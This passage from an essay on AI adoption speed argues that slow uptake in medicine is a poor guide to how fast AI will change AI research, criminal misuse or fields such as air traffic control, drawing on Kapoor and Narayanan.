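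AI companies that use AI for their own research face even fewer obstacles. The developer is also the user, so it doesn't have to sell to an outside buyer or persuade an insurer. The record in medicine is therefore no reason to expect AI to change AI research slowly, and a forecaster who treated it as one would probably set their dates too late for everything that depends on that research.

Medicine is an even worse guide to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal with a capable model needs no budget approval and doesn't care whether the system is safe for other people. Criminals could therefore be quick to use AI to attack hospitals' computers even if hospitals are slow to adopt it.

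Other fields may face obstacles as large as those in medicine, or larger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising are obvious. Individual controllers presumably can't try a new system on their phones, as doctors did with OpenEvidence, so they lack even that faster route to adoption.
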